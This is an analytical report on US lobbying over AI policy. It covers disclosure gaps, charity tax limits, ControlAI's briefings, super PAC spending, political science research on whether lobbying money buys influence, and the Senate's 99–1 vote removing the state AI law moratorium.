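Whether contact with Congress has to be disclosed depends as much on pay as on the form of contact. Alex Amadori of ControlAI says the organization is setting up volunteer groups around the country to brief their own federal representatives about extinction. If a hundred volunteers each visited three offices, they would hold 300 meetings and file nothing. Paid researchers also don't have to be listed as lobbyists if lobbying takes less than a fifth of their time.

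### The tax limits on charities

Charities have another reason to keep most of their work outside the definition of lobbying. Groups exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, whose donors can deduct their gifts, may not make lobbying a "substantial part" of what they do. Because nobody knows exactly what "substantial" means, section 501(h) lets most charities choose a numerical limit instead. The limit is a share of what the charity spends on its exempt purposes, and the share falls as the budget grows. For a charity that spends $5 million a year:

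| Part of the budget | Share allowed for lobbying | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $3.5 million | 5% | $175,000 |
| Total: $5 million | | $400,000 |

Only a quarter of that total, $100,000, can go to grassroots lobbying. The overall limit is capped at $1 million, which a charity reaches with a budget of $17 million. A charity that exceeds its limit owes a 25 percent tax on the excess and can lose its tax exemption if it goes far over for several years.

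Even a charity that used its full allowance would therefore spend only 8 percent of its budget on lobbying as the tax code defines it. The other $4.6 million could pay for research, public education and briefings that take no view on specific legislation. A study that does take a view can still count as education if it sets out the facts fully and fairly and doesn't tell readers to contact their representatives.

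A social welfare group under section 501(c)(4) could spend all $5 million on lobbying for its cause, but its donors get no charitable deduction. Companies face no cap either, though they generally can't deduct federal lobbying expenses. A low lobbying total may therefore mean that a company has little interest in Congress or that a charity has reached its legal limit.

### What ControlAI has filed

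ControlAI publishes its own counts of contact with Congress, which makes it a useful test of how much the filings miss. It says it has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025 on extinction risk and the need to prohibit superintelligence. It also says it has helped people send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials.

The British organization ControlAI took on its first known lobbyist in Washington, Akash Wasil, in February 2024, and took on the firm Chamber Hill Strategies a week later. The firm's first report on its deepfake work, in U.S. Senate records, lists $20,000 in income and three lobbyists, two of them former congressional staff. One of those two, Jennifer Bell, had worked for the Senate Finance Committee and for John Thune, who became Senate majority leader in 2025, according to ProPublica.

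That engagement is slightly relevant to a dispute about ControlAI's candor. A critic on an online forum accused the group's leaders of deliberately blurring extinction risk with other AI issues. Miotti, the group's chief executive, replied with a list of public statements about extinction going back to 2023. The 2024 report doesn't settle the dispute, because a group can warn of extinction in public and lobby on deepfakes in the same quarter.

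ControlAI's US lobbying registration dates from July 2025, about when it says the briefings began, and its outside lobbyist's dates from March 2026. An employee who spends months telling congressional offices that the country needs a ban is probably lobbying under the LDA, even if no bill to create one exists yet. The briefings are therefore a poor example of lobbying outside the disclosure system.

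No figure has been found for its reported spending since then. That is weak evidence that a report is missing, and even weaker evidence that the group broke the filing rules. The latest known change to its US registry entry came the day after second-quarter reports were due, which is consistent with a recent filing but doesn't prove one.

Even complete reports would show little about the campaign's message. Senator Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligence on 23 September 2026, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, so ControlAI could not have named it in any report for a quarter before July.

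### What a briefing count establishes

Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, report meeting 18 members of Congress in person, about 3 percent of the 535 voting members, and briefing more than 90 congressional offices. Most of the "over 100 members of Congress and staff" briefed must therefore have been staff. The phrase is easy to misread as over 100 members, which would be nearly a fifth of Congress.

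The published accounts also disagree about how long this took. Miotti (2026) reports that the count had already reached "90+" offices by March. The other figures come from a May 2026 assessment co-written by lgonza. The assessment discloses a conflict of interest, since its authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI.

| Account | Members met | Offices briefed | Staff | Period | Offices per full-time worker per month |
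|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and colleagues | 18 | Over 90 | About 1 | 5 months | 18 |
| lgonza | 18 | Over 90 | About 1.2 | About 9 months | 8 |

The assessment may have paired an older count with a later date, or the two accounts may have measured from different start dates. Either way, one advocate's apparent productivity changes by a factor of two.

Miotti and colleagues say that with a $50 million annual budget they could hire about 18 advocates for Congress, enough in principle to meet every member within three to six months. At the rate ControlAI's one staff member met members over five months, 18 advocates would need about eight months, and at the slower rate about a year and a half. The plan could still work if new advocates got meetings faster, as ControlAI expects, but meetings in the US have not happened at that pace so far.

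If the count is accurate, people in more than 90 offices agreed to listen. The count doesn't show how long they listened, whether they handled AI policy, or whether they passed anything on to the member. One video call with a junior aide and an hour with a committee chair's legislative director would each add one office to the count.

Outsiders can't easily check the number, because Congress keeps no public log of its meetings with lobbyists. Canada requires lobbyists to report many of their meetings with officials monthly. Miotti and colleagues claim that ControlAI's one Canadian staff member held more meetings with representatives in February than any other lobbyist or advocate, and skeptics can check that claim against Canada's public registry.

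ControlAI's British results are easier to verify because supporters sign a public statement on AI risk by name. By May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed, and lgonza reports that about half of those who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. There is no comparable list for the 90 American offices, and the British conversion rate can't substitute for one. The request was also different, since British legislators were asked to support binding regulation of the most powerful systems rather than a global ban.

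There is some outside evidence of ControlAI's access to Congress. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu lists it among the supporters of a bill requiring a "kill switch" for AI systems, along with the AI Policy Network, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI. The listing does not show whether ControlAI had any influence on the bill's text.

The 195,000 messages probably came from far fewer people. Miotti's account gives an earlier total of more than 160,000 messages from over 30,000 people in the United States and Britain, or about five each. At the same rate, roughly 37,000 people would have sent 195,000 messages. Most of the messages probably came from Americans, since lgonza puts the emails from British subscribers at just over 10,000. Even if every message had gone to Congress, each member would have received an average of about 360 over many months.

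People who write to their own senators are not lobbyists. ControlAI's spending to build the tool and recruit them is grassroots lobbying, which a filer using the LDA's own accounting method leaves out of its total.

### Unreported work by industry

Companies use the same exemptions. Their executives testify, their researchers answer questions from committee staff, and their policy teams include people who lobby too little to register. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) cites academics who told the Associated Press that AI lobbyists gain an edge over impartial policy groups by presenting their contacts as education. ControlAI describes its own meetings in much the same way, though most lobbyists in both groups are presumably registered.

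Strategic advisers are harder to trace. A former official can tell a client which senator to approach, what to say and when to say it, without contacting a covered official. Tom Daschle, the former Democratic leader in the Senate, advised clients for about a decade before he registered as a lobbyist in 2016. Critics called this the "Daschle loophole", but the LDA does not forbid it. If the advice supported someone else's lobbying contacts, the client's report may include the adviser's fee, but it need not name the adviser.

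Trade-group dues leave a smaller gap in the filings than they seem to, because a company should already include the part that pays for lobbying in its own reported total. The rest pays for research, events and lawsuits, which lobbying reports don't cover. NetChoice, for example, reports little lobbying and is best known for suing states over their technology laws.

Advertising can be a much larger omission. In late 2025 Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to the political network Leading the Future, announced a $10 million campaign for a national AI law. That is more than OpenAI and Anthropic together reported spending on lobbying that year. Such a group files no LDA report if it has no registered lobbyists, even if its advertisements are aimed directly at Congress.

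The best-known estimate of unregistered lobbying comes from the political scientists Timothy LaPira and Herschel Thomas. They drew a random sample of people from a commercial directory of Washington lobbyists and policy advocates, researched their careers, and checked whether each had registered. About half had not, which suggests that Washington had roughly as many unregistered advocates as registered ones.

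Bloomberg Government's figure of almost $130 million for lobbying firms' AI work in 2025 would double to about $260 million if unregistered advocates were as common in AI as in LaPira and Thomas's sample and cost their clients as much as registered lobbyists. Both assumptions are doubtful. The sample dates from around 2012, before AI was a major subject in Congress, and some of the people in it may have done little that resembled lobbying. Many of the unregistered advocates would have fallen below the LDA's thresholds, so they could lawfully stay unregistered.

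Reports can also overstate federal lobbying spending. ProPublica warns that some organizations include spending on state lobbying or other legal work.

### Election spending

Super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) instead. Their advertisements are not contact with Congress, but they help decide who is elected to it. Members who see this spending in a colleague's race may also be influenced by it without hearing from a lobbyist.

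Leading the Future had spent more than $24 million on primaries by the end of June 2026, and Public First Action, a nonprofit with several PACs, had spent $20 million. The totals are from CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), which used FEC data. They will have grown since, because both groups were holding most of their money for the remaining primaries and the general election. Leading the Future had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, and Public First Action said it had raised $80 million by June.

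Leading the Future, whose donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, wants a single national framework for AI. Public First Action is more supportive of state laws and has fought attempts to override them. The two groups took opposite sides in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Public First Action backed Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Bores lost, and at that point he was the only candidate backed by Public First Action to have done so.

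The labels "industry" and "safety" oversimplify the two networks. Both accept some rules, and Leading the Future supported the final, weaker version of the law that Bores had sponsored. Public First Action received $20 million from Anthropic, an AI developer. Moore describes this as money for a super PAC, but a spokesman told CNBC that it could pay only for educating the public about AI policy. The group doesn't disclose its other donors. Moore also reports $65 million from Meta for its own super PACs, but those have concentrated on state races, so little of that money directly affects Congress.

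Many of the advertisements never mention AI. According to Moore, most of those Leading the Future ran up to February did not. Leaving AI out copies a tactic the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. Candidates would know who had paid for such an advertisement, even though voters would learn nothing from it about the dispute.

### Fellowships and philanthropy

Critics of the AI safety movement argue that its lobbying reports conceal its real reach. In the best-known version of this argument, Politico reported in October 2023 that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy was paying for AI policy fellows through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Some of the fellows worked for congressional committees that were helping to shape AI rules. The critics feared that the program would lead lawmakers to focus on speculative catastrophes instead of present harms such as bias, and to favor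 rules that suited the leading AI companies.

None of this appears in lobbying reports. The LDA treats anyone working as a congressional employee as an official whom others lobby, even if an outside organization pays the salary. Ten fellows at $100,000 each would cost $1 million a year, slightly more than all the groups mainly concerned with AI catastrophe are known to have spent on lobbying in 2025. Grants to think tanks whose researchers brief Congress would add to the total.

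The allied groups also share people. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Public First Action, co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation. He launched the Public First effort with Chris Stewart, who lobbies for the AI Policy Network. Someone who looked up each organization separately would see two lobbying clients and a political nonprofit, and could easily miss the people who connect them.

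Horizon replies that it is nonpartisan, takes no policy positions, and lets host offices choose and direct their fellows. Congress has few staff with technical training, and outside organizations have long supplied them. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in congressional offices since 1973. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped fund a group of the association's AI fellows in the Senate, so industry money also reaches congressional staff through fellowships.

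The allied groups don't all want the same thing. ControlAI doesn't support a moratorium on data centers because it says a moratorium wouldn't deal with extinction, and much of Encode's work concerns harms other than extinction. Treating their combined budgets as one hidden campaign would overstate how far the groups agree.

The critics are right that fellowships give the funders a presence the filings don't show. They are less convincing when they treat a fellow as the funder's agent, because a fellow answers to the member every day and has a career to think about. Still, an office may come to worry more about AI if it hears about the subject from someone who chose it out of fear of catastrophe, even if nobody instructs that person.

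### Which side's total is further off

Industry almost certainly has more unreported spending in dollars than the advocates do, but the advocates' reported total is so small that even a modest omission would change it by a large percentage. The next table starts with estimated lobbying spending from January to June 2026 by the seven large companies and by the groups mainly concerned with AI catastrophe, then adds unreported spending in steps.

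| What the totals include | Companies' side | Advocates' side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated lobbying only | $42 million | $0.46 million | 92 to 1 |
| Plus an equal amount of unregistered lobbying for companies | $84 million | $0.46 million | 183 to 1 |
| Plus $5 million of research, education and fellowships for advocates | $84 million | $5.5 million | 15 to 1 |
| Plus election spending to the end of June | $108 million | $25.5 million | 4 to 1 |

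The $5 million is a guess, and the table leaves out the companies' spending on research and education. The last row is the roughest. It counts Leading the Future's spending as the companies' and Public First Action's as the advocates', although neither match is exact, and it includes some money spent before January.

Britain offers a partial check, because its ministers must publish their meetings. lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry or its supporters between late 2024 and late 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, there were nearly nine meetings with industry for every one with anyone else. The comparison overstates industry's lead over ControlAI, which had focused on backbench legislators, whose meetings are not public. Even so, the published meetings show that companies have far more access to ministers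 than consultant-lobbyist registrations alone would suggest.

Relative to what each side reports, the advocates' total is probably more understated than the companies'. Unreported spending of $42 million would double the companies' figure, while $5 million would multiply the advocates' by about twelve. But if the companies' unreported spending equals what they report, the advocates would need roughly $84 million of unreported work in six months to match them, excluding election spending, and nothing known about the advocates' budgets suggests spending on that scale.

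## Whether lobbying effort predicts influence

AI companies outspend extinction-risk groups on lobbying by a wide margin, and it is tempting to conclude that the companies get their way in Congress. The full argument runs like this:

1. The AI industry reports far more lobbying than extinction-risk groups do.
2. More lobbying gets an organization more access to members of Congress and their staff.
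3. Access changes what members do.
4. The industry therefore gets the laws it wants, and extinction-risk groups don't.

The filings are good evidence for the first step. The other three are claims about how Congress works, and researchers have tested versions of them on subjects other than AI. The research supports the second step fairly well and the third in a modified form, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

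### From money to access

The clearest evidence on access is a field experiment in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016). They worked with CREDO Action, a liberal political organization that wanted more representatives to cosponsor a bill banning a chemical. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action emailed the offices of 191 representatives, all from one party, and asked each for a half-hour meeting with about a dozen of the organization's local members.

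All these prospective visitors had donated to political campaigns, but only some offices were told this. Similar offices were grouped in threes, and one in each group was chosen at random to get an email calling the visitors "local campaign donors". The emails to the other two called them "local constituents".

| Most senior person offered | Offices told about donors | Offices told about constituents |
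|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress or chief of staff | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| Any senior official, including those above | 18.8% | 5.5% |
| Anyone at all | 51.6% | 56.7% |

Calling the visitors donors didn't get them more meetings, but the meetings they got were with more senior people. The top row represents about 8 of the 64 offices told that the visitors were donors, compared with 3 of the 127 that weren't. These counts are small, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but one that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred.

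However, the experiment tested campaign donations, while the second premise is about lobbying. The result doesn't show that a company with 80 lobbyists gets more meetings than one with eight, though it may. The emails also didn't claim that the visitors had donated to the member they hoped to meet, so an extinction-risk group whose volunteers had donated to any campaign could truthfully have sent the same message, whatever its lobbying budget. ControlAI reportedly met with members through the work of roughly one person, which also suggests that a small budget doesn't rule out access.

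### From access to action

The same experiment provides almost no evidence about the third premise. Only nine of the 191 representatives cosponsored the bill during the study, the same share of each group, and the House never voted on it. Several of the offices that later cosponsored the bill had never answered the emails. Kalla and Broockman say these numbers are too small to show how contributions affect legislation.

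*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) models lobbying as a subsidy, in which lobbyists use their access to supply policy information, political intelligence and labor to legislators who already share their clients' goals. Earlier theories, which treated lobbying as a way to buy votes or change legislators' minds, do not explain very well why lobbyists spend so much time with people who already agree with them.

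Lobbying can change how hard members of Congress work on a subject without changing their positions. A senator who cares about AI risk, veterans' health and rural hospitals may have only one aide to cover all three. If an advocacy group drafts a testing bill and finds the witnesses for a hearing, the senator can do more on AI risk without doing less on anything else. The same help is no use to a senator who thinks the bill is a bad idea.

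If this is right, the third premise needs rewording in a way that is more favorable to small groups. A group with a few lobbyists could plausibly get a bill introduced by helping one sympathetic office. Assembling a majority would be much harder, because subsidies don't create new allies. The theory also makes bills and hearings ambiguous evidence of influence, since a senator who sponsors a group's favorite bill may have been planning something similar anyway.

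### Does the richer side win?

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues tested the conclusion more directly. They drew a random sample from federal lobbying reports, weighted toward the most active organizations, and asked lobbyists to name the last federal issue they had worked on, which produced 98 issues, from trade with China to the fees of social workers in nursing facilities. The team conducted more than 300 interviews between 1999 and 2002, divided the participants into 214 "sides", each wanting a particular outcome, and followed every issue for about four years.

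This study started with the issues lobbyists were working on, rather than with famous fights or recorded votes as most lobbying studies do, so it includes the obscure and hopeless causes that make up much of lobbyists' work. For each issue, it tested whether the side with more of a given resource got what it wanted.

| Resource | Issues compared | Side with more of it won |
|---|---|---|
| Former officials working as lobbyists | 40 | 55% |
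| Membership | 64 | 53% |
| Lobbying spending | 64 | 52% |
| Business financial resources | 37 | 48% |
| Campaign contributions | 64 | 47% |
| Allies in party leadership or the White House | 31 | 45% |

Baumgartner and colleagues argue that if money bought influence, the richer side would win 80 percent of the time, or at least 60 percent. The richer side actually won 52 percent of the time, but with only 64 issues, the margin of error is about 12 points either way. The data therefore rule out 80 percent but not 60 percent.

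Rich sides often faced rich opponents. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance in overall resources, and these are the closest comparison to the gap between big technology companies and extinction-risk groups. The much richer side won six of the seven cases in which it defended existing policy. When it sought a change, it got one in five of 12 cases, or 42 percent. Policy changed in 40 percent of all the issues on which the study could compare the two sides' resources, so being much richer hardly seems to have helped the challengers, though 12 cases are too few for a firm conclusion.

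Rich and poor organizations also often worked together. Drug companies and AIDS activists usually fought over prices, but they lobbied jointly for a program to buy AIDS drugs for people without adequate insurance. The companies put in $5,000 each and the activist groups $500 each. When such a coalition wins, its poorest member wins too, which weakens the link between an organization's budget and its success.

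The spending ratios in the filings compare types of organization, so they don't show how much each side of an AI bill spent. On a chip-export bill, the AI Policy Network might share a side with national-security groups that have no interest in extinction risk, and the seven large companies might not all be on the other side. Baumgartner and colleagues found businesses on opposing sides of most issues.

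Citizens groups, the study's term for advocacy organizations without a business or professional interest, did better than one would expect from their budgets. Their average lobbying spending was about $178,000, a sixth of the average corporation's. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007), an earlier paper from the same project, found that citizens groups made up about 14 percent of lobbying registrants but 26 percent of the participants that insiders named as important. Business won nine of the 16 issues in which it faced a coalition of citizens groups with unions or professional associations, and nine of the 11 in which it faced labor unions.

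When the team controlled for government allies and opponents, a resource advantage still helped over the first two years. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile in relative resources raised the estimated chance of success from 76 to 94 percent for sides defending existing policy and from 17 to 32 percent for sides seeking a change. After four years, the effect had weakened for defenders and disappeared for challengers.

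The White House's position mattered more than lobbying effort. Defenders of existing policy had an estimated 88 percent chance of keeping it in place for two years if the administration wasn't pushing for a change, and a 29 percent chance if it was. A count of the lobbyists working on Congress doesn't measure the administration's position.

Some other research attributes much more influence to organized interests. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts the 98-issue study with work by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who examined over 2,000 policy questions from opinion polls. They found that the positions of 30 leading interest groups and the ten industries that lobbied most were much better predictors of policy than public opinion was.

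The two findings are compatible because Gilens and Page compared organized groups with the public, while Baumgartner and colleagues mostly compared organized groups with each other. Lobbies as a class could have more influence than the general public even if the richer side won only half of the disputes between lobbies. Gilens and Page also measured what groups wanted, not what they spent on a particular issue, so their result only weakly supports inferring influence from spending.

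### Small effects that still pay

*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang 2016) gives a good explanation of why companies would keep spending money on lobbying if it has so little effect. The study covers 538 energy policies that came before Congress in 2007 and 2008, when energy firms and their associations spent about $608 million on lobbying.

Kang tracked individual policies because provisions move from one bill to another. For example, one energy bill in the sample died, but its solar tax credit became law as part of the rescue package for the financial industry. A researcher who tracked only the bill would have wrongly recorded a defeat for solar lobbyists.

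Only 45 of the 538 policies became law. Lobbying changed the chance of enactment for the policies it targeted by an average of 0.05 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 0.02 to 0.4. Yet the estimated return on the money was between 137 and 152 percent, because the average policy was worth about $802 million to the coal industry, which spent about $292,000 on each one it lobbied on. At that value, an extra tenth of a percentage point in the chance of enactment is worth about $800,000, well over twice the cost.

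This might apply to AI as well. Suppose a federal rule would cost AI developers $10 billion. Lobbying that cut the chance of the rule by 0.05 percentage points would save them $5 million on average, which is close to what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying in 2025. The companies could be spending sensibly and still have almost no effect on whether the rule passes.

To split each filer's total spending among policies, Kang makes the strong assumption that firms keep lobbying until the last dollar spent brings in just one dollar of expected benefit. The estimated returns depend on this assumption, which presupposes that lobbying is worth doing, so the model would have trouble detecting an industry that was wasting its money. The small effect on enactment is more interesting, though it too comes from one sector in one Congress.

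Kang's estimate also covers only policies already written into a bill. It excludes lobbying that keeps an idea out of every bill or gets a new idea into one. An extinction-risk group with no bill to support would mostly be trying to get new ideas into bills.

### Blocking is easier than passing

Of the 98 issues that Baumgartner and colleagues followed, 68 had seen no change after two years and 58 had seen none after four. Supporters of a bill have to get it past committees, both chambers and the president, while opponents need to stop it at only one of those stages. Supporters also have to get busy people to pay attention.

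Leech and colleagues describe a coalition of almost 100 business and consumer groups that campaigned to repeal a 3 percent federal tax on telephone service and faced no organized opposition. The House passed the repeal in May 2000 with two votes against, but Senate leaders had other priorities and the session ended. By the next Congress, the budget surplus that had made the repeal affordable was gone. If an extinction-risk bill dies in committee, it may likewise have failed because of competing priorities, limited time or a changed budget, even if no company lobbied against it.

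Lobbying may also work better against a policy than for one. In Kang's model, $3 million from a single group raises a policy's chance of passing by at most 0.05 percentage points, but the same sum spent in opposition can lower it by about 1.2 points. The second estimate is imprecise, and Kang notes that the difference may disappear under another version of the model. Some support comes from a study of lobbying on a major 2009 climate bill, summarized in Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*. The study found that firms expecting to lose money from the bill lobbied more effectively.

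The odds favor whichever side opposes a change, and that isn't always the AI industry. They favor companies when a safety group wants Congress to require safety tests, and safety groups when a company wants Congress to override state AI laws. If Congress did neither, each side could claim that it had blocked the other, but Congress might have done nothing anyway.

Baumgartner and colleagues point out that existing policy already reflects earlier lobbying. Banks, for example, had secured a profitable place in the federal student loan system long before the study began, so they only needed to keep it. Measuring only policy changes during the study's four years would miss the banks' biggest success. This problem is probably smaller for AI for now, because AI lobbyists have fewer old federal programs to defend.

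### When spending follows the threat

Organizations often lobby more because they are under threat. Anthropic's quarterly spending rose more than fivefold between early 2025 and mid-2026, while it clashed with the Trump administration and came under new export controls. It is far more likely that these troubles, along with the company's rapid growth, led to the spending than that lobbying worsened its treatment by the government.

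This problem can bias results in either direction. Money will look more powerful than it is if groups give it to politicians who already agree with them, and weaker if they concentrate on wavering politicians, because those recipients will still vote their way less often than firm allies do. Kalla and Broockman cite a survey of campaign finance research that found over three-quarters of it was inconclusive or reached contradictory results. Their experiment avoids the problem by assigning the donor label at random, which researchers can't do with a lobbying budget like Meta's.

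Opposing lobbying efforts also offset each other, which hides their effects. In the 98-issue study, sides with more resources tended to face opponents with more resources, with a correlation of about 0.4. If a company's lobbying lowers a bill's chances by ten points and an advocacy campaign raises them by ten, the bill's chances don't change. Both efforts then appear to have had no effect, even though the chances would have moved ten points against either side if it alone had not lobbied. In Kang's data, about a fifth of the effect disappeared in this way when both sides lobbied.

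Lobbying successes are hardest to find when they consist of keeping someone from acting. One lobbyist told Baumgartner and colleagues about a close ally in Congress who voted the lobbyist's way on a bill but wouldn't press other members to do the same. The lobbyist blamed the ally's wish to raise money from business, especially high-tech firms. The recorded vote looks like a win for the lobbyist's side, but if the lobbyist was right, business did influence the member, and the only effect was that he didn't press his colleagues.

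### How much a spending gap should change one's mind

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how little the first premise can contribute by itself. Someone who has no idea whether spending usually decides the outcome in Congress or makes little difference gives each view a 50 percent chance. They then learn that AI companies outspend extinction-risk groups by more than ten to one.

If spending decides outcomes, a gap like that is very likely, say 95 percent. But it is nearly as likely if spending makes little difference, say 90 percent. Large companies have more money, lobby on taxes and government contracts as well as AI, and can profit from tiny effects. By Bayes' rule, the chance that spending decides outcomes becomes:

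(0.50 × 0.95) ÷ (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.90) = 0.51

The gap has moved the estimate by one percentage point. A larger gap wouldn't help much unless one view predicted a gap of that size and the other didn't.

The results of lobbying fights are more useful. Suppose the richer side wins 80 percent of comparable fights if spending determines who wins, and 50 percent if it doesn't. The next table starts from 50 percent each time.

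| Observation | Chance if spending decides | Chance if it makes little difference | New estimate that spending decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending gap above ten to one | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Richer side wins one fight | 80% | 50% | 62% |
| Richer side loses one fight | 20% | 50% | 29% |
| Richer side wins 8 of 10 | 30% | 4% | 87% |
| Richer side wins 5 of 10 | 3% | 25% | 10% |

An observer learns more from the outcome of one legislative fight than from the whole spending gap, and ten outcomes come close to settling the question. However, the calculation assumes that the fights are independent, and ten votes on versions of the same proposal would be much weaker evidence than votes on ten separate issues.

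A win by the richer side is stronger evidence that spending decides outcomes if that side was trying to change policy rather than defend it. If richer defenders of existing policy win 90 percent of the time when spending decides outcomes and 70 percent when it doesn't, one more win for them raises the probability that spending decides outcomes only from 50 to 56 percent. If richer challengers win 60 percent of the time when spending decides outcomes and 30 percent when it doesn't, a win for them raises it from 50 to 67 percent. For AI, a company's success in passing a law it wanted is therefore better evidence of the power of money than the defeat of a bill it opposed.

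### Better evidence

Changes in lobbying that have nothing to do with a bill's prospects would help separate cause from effect. If an advocacy group lost its main donor for unrelated reasons and its bills then stopped attracting cosponsors, while similar bills from other groups kept attracting them, that would suggest its lobbying had mattered. The study of Senate aides who became lobbyists used the same kind of change, but to explain the lobbyists' revenue rather than what Congress did.

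A bill's wording can also be evidence of influence. If a group sent an office an unusual definition in March and the same definition appeared in the office's bill in May, the group probably had some influence on the text. The match would not show whether the bill would have existed without the group, or whether the definition affected the bill's chances of passing.

An advocacy group could also run an experiment. ControlAI wants to brief every member of Congress but can't brief them all at once. If it chose the order at random, it could compare cosponsorship among the members it had briefed and those still waiting. The experiment could miss a real effect, though. In the chemical-ban study, about 5 percent of representatives signed on. With 535 members in two equal groups, a briefing that doubled that rate would produce about 27 cosponsors in one group and 13 in the other, a difference that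 a standard statistical test would detect only slightly more than half the time. A smaller effect would probably go undetected. Even so, the group would learn more about whether its briefings work than it would by briefing members in whatever order they reply.

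## Bills and hearings checked against the filings

Lobbying money does not seem to have decided AI legislation in Congress since 2025. Despite their spending advantage, the large AI companies lost their biggest fight by 99 votes to 1. Nvidia won a fight over chip exports in 2025, but by December 2026 it was close to losing a similar one. Extinction-risk groups shared some of the winning side's goals, though their allies were usually much larger and had other motives.

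| Measure | What the spending gap predicts | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | Passage | Removed by the Senate on 1 July 2025 |
| Preemption in the 2026 defense bill and in later bills | Passage | Left out of the defense bill; no later bill has passed |
| GAIN AI Act | Unclear, because big companies disagreed | Left out of the 2026 defense bill |
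| AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts | Unclear, for the same reason | Cleared for the 2027 defense bill, but not yet law |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Failure | No reported floor vote |

### The moratorium on state AI laws

The Senate Commerce Committee released its version of the moratorium on 5 June 2025, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Under that version, states would have had to pause AI regulation for ten years to get a share of $500 million in new broadband money. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) describes the measure as the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta. Two White House technology advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, also supported it.

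Encode reported lobbying the Senate on the issue that spring and spent about $50,000 on all its federal lobbying that quarter. The AI Policy Network had only just registered, and ControlAI's US organization had not yet registered. Based on the spending gap, an observer would have expected the companies to win easily.

Much of the opposition came from people who don't file lobbying reports, so their appeals to senators don't count toward either side's reported spending. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* lists legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors.

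Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was probably the decisive senator. She objected that the moratorium would undermine state laws on children's safety and consumer privacy, and she negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee's chairman. The compromise would have shortened the pause to five years and exempted some laws, such as those protecting children or country musicians, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. Opponents argued that even this version would hurt consumers. On 30 June Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Republican Susan Collins and Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey in proposing to remove the moratorium altogether. The Senate voted to remove it at about 4:30 the next morning, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025).

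Senators' opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the margin suggests. Once the deal had collapsed, the moratorium's supporters had little to gain by voting to keep it, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Thom Tillis cast the only vote against removal. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat wanted the moratorium removed, four Republican votes were enough. A vote two days earlier, when Blackburn was still committed to the compromise, might have been close.

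The main sponsors didn't mention extinction in the reasons they gave. On the Senate floor, Blackburn praised states for protecting children online and for protecting entertainers, podcasters and authors, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*. Cantwell mentioned robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

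These reasons suggest that the extinction-risk groups had allies with more money or more local influence than their own. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. The main songwriters' association paid registered lobbyists more than Anthropic did. Those payments also covered other subjects, so they can't be credited to the moratorium fight, but they show that both sides had money. The trial lawyers' association later named the moratorium in a lobbying report for early 2026.

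Speeches are imperfect evidence of what persuaded a senator. A group that feared extinction would have been wise to talk about children when it visited Blackburn's office, and Encode already works on child sexual exploitation imagery. Safety groups may also have helped organize the opposition in ways that no speech or filing records. Still, Blackburn would have had to answer to the same governors, parents and musicians even if no extinction-risk group had lobbied, so the groups probably deserve a small share of the credit.

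The vote is evidence against the idea that spending decides outcomes, because the richer side wanted a change, had help from the White House, and lost. With the invented numbers used earlier for richer challengers, one such loss lowers the estimated probability of that idea from 50 to 36 percent.

### Preemption after the moratorium

Supporters of preemption tried again in late 2025, this time in the annual defense bill. Congressional leaders left preemption out of the final text, so no recorded vote shows who opposed it. Lobbying reports are little help either, since many filers named only the bill as a whole.

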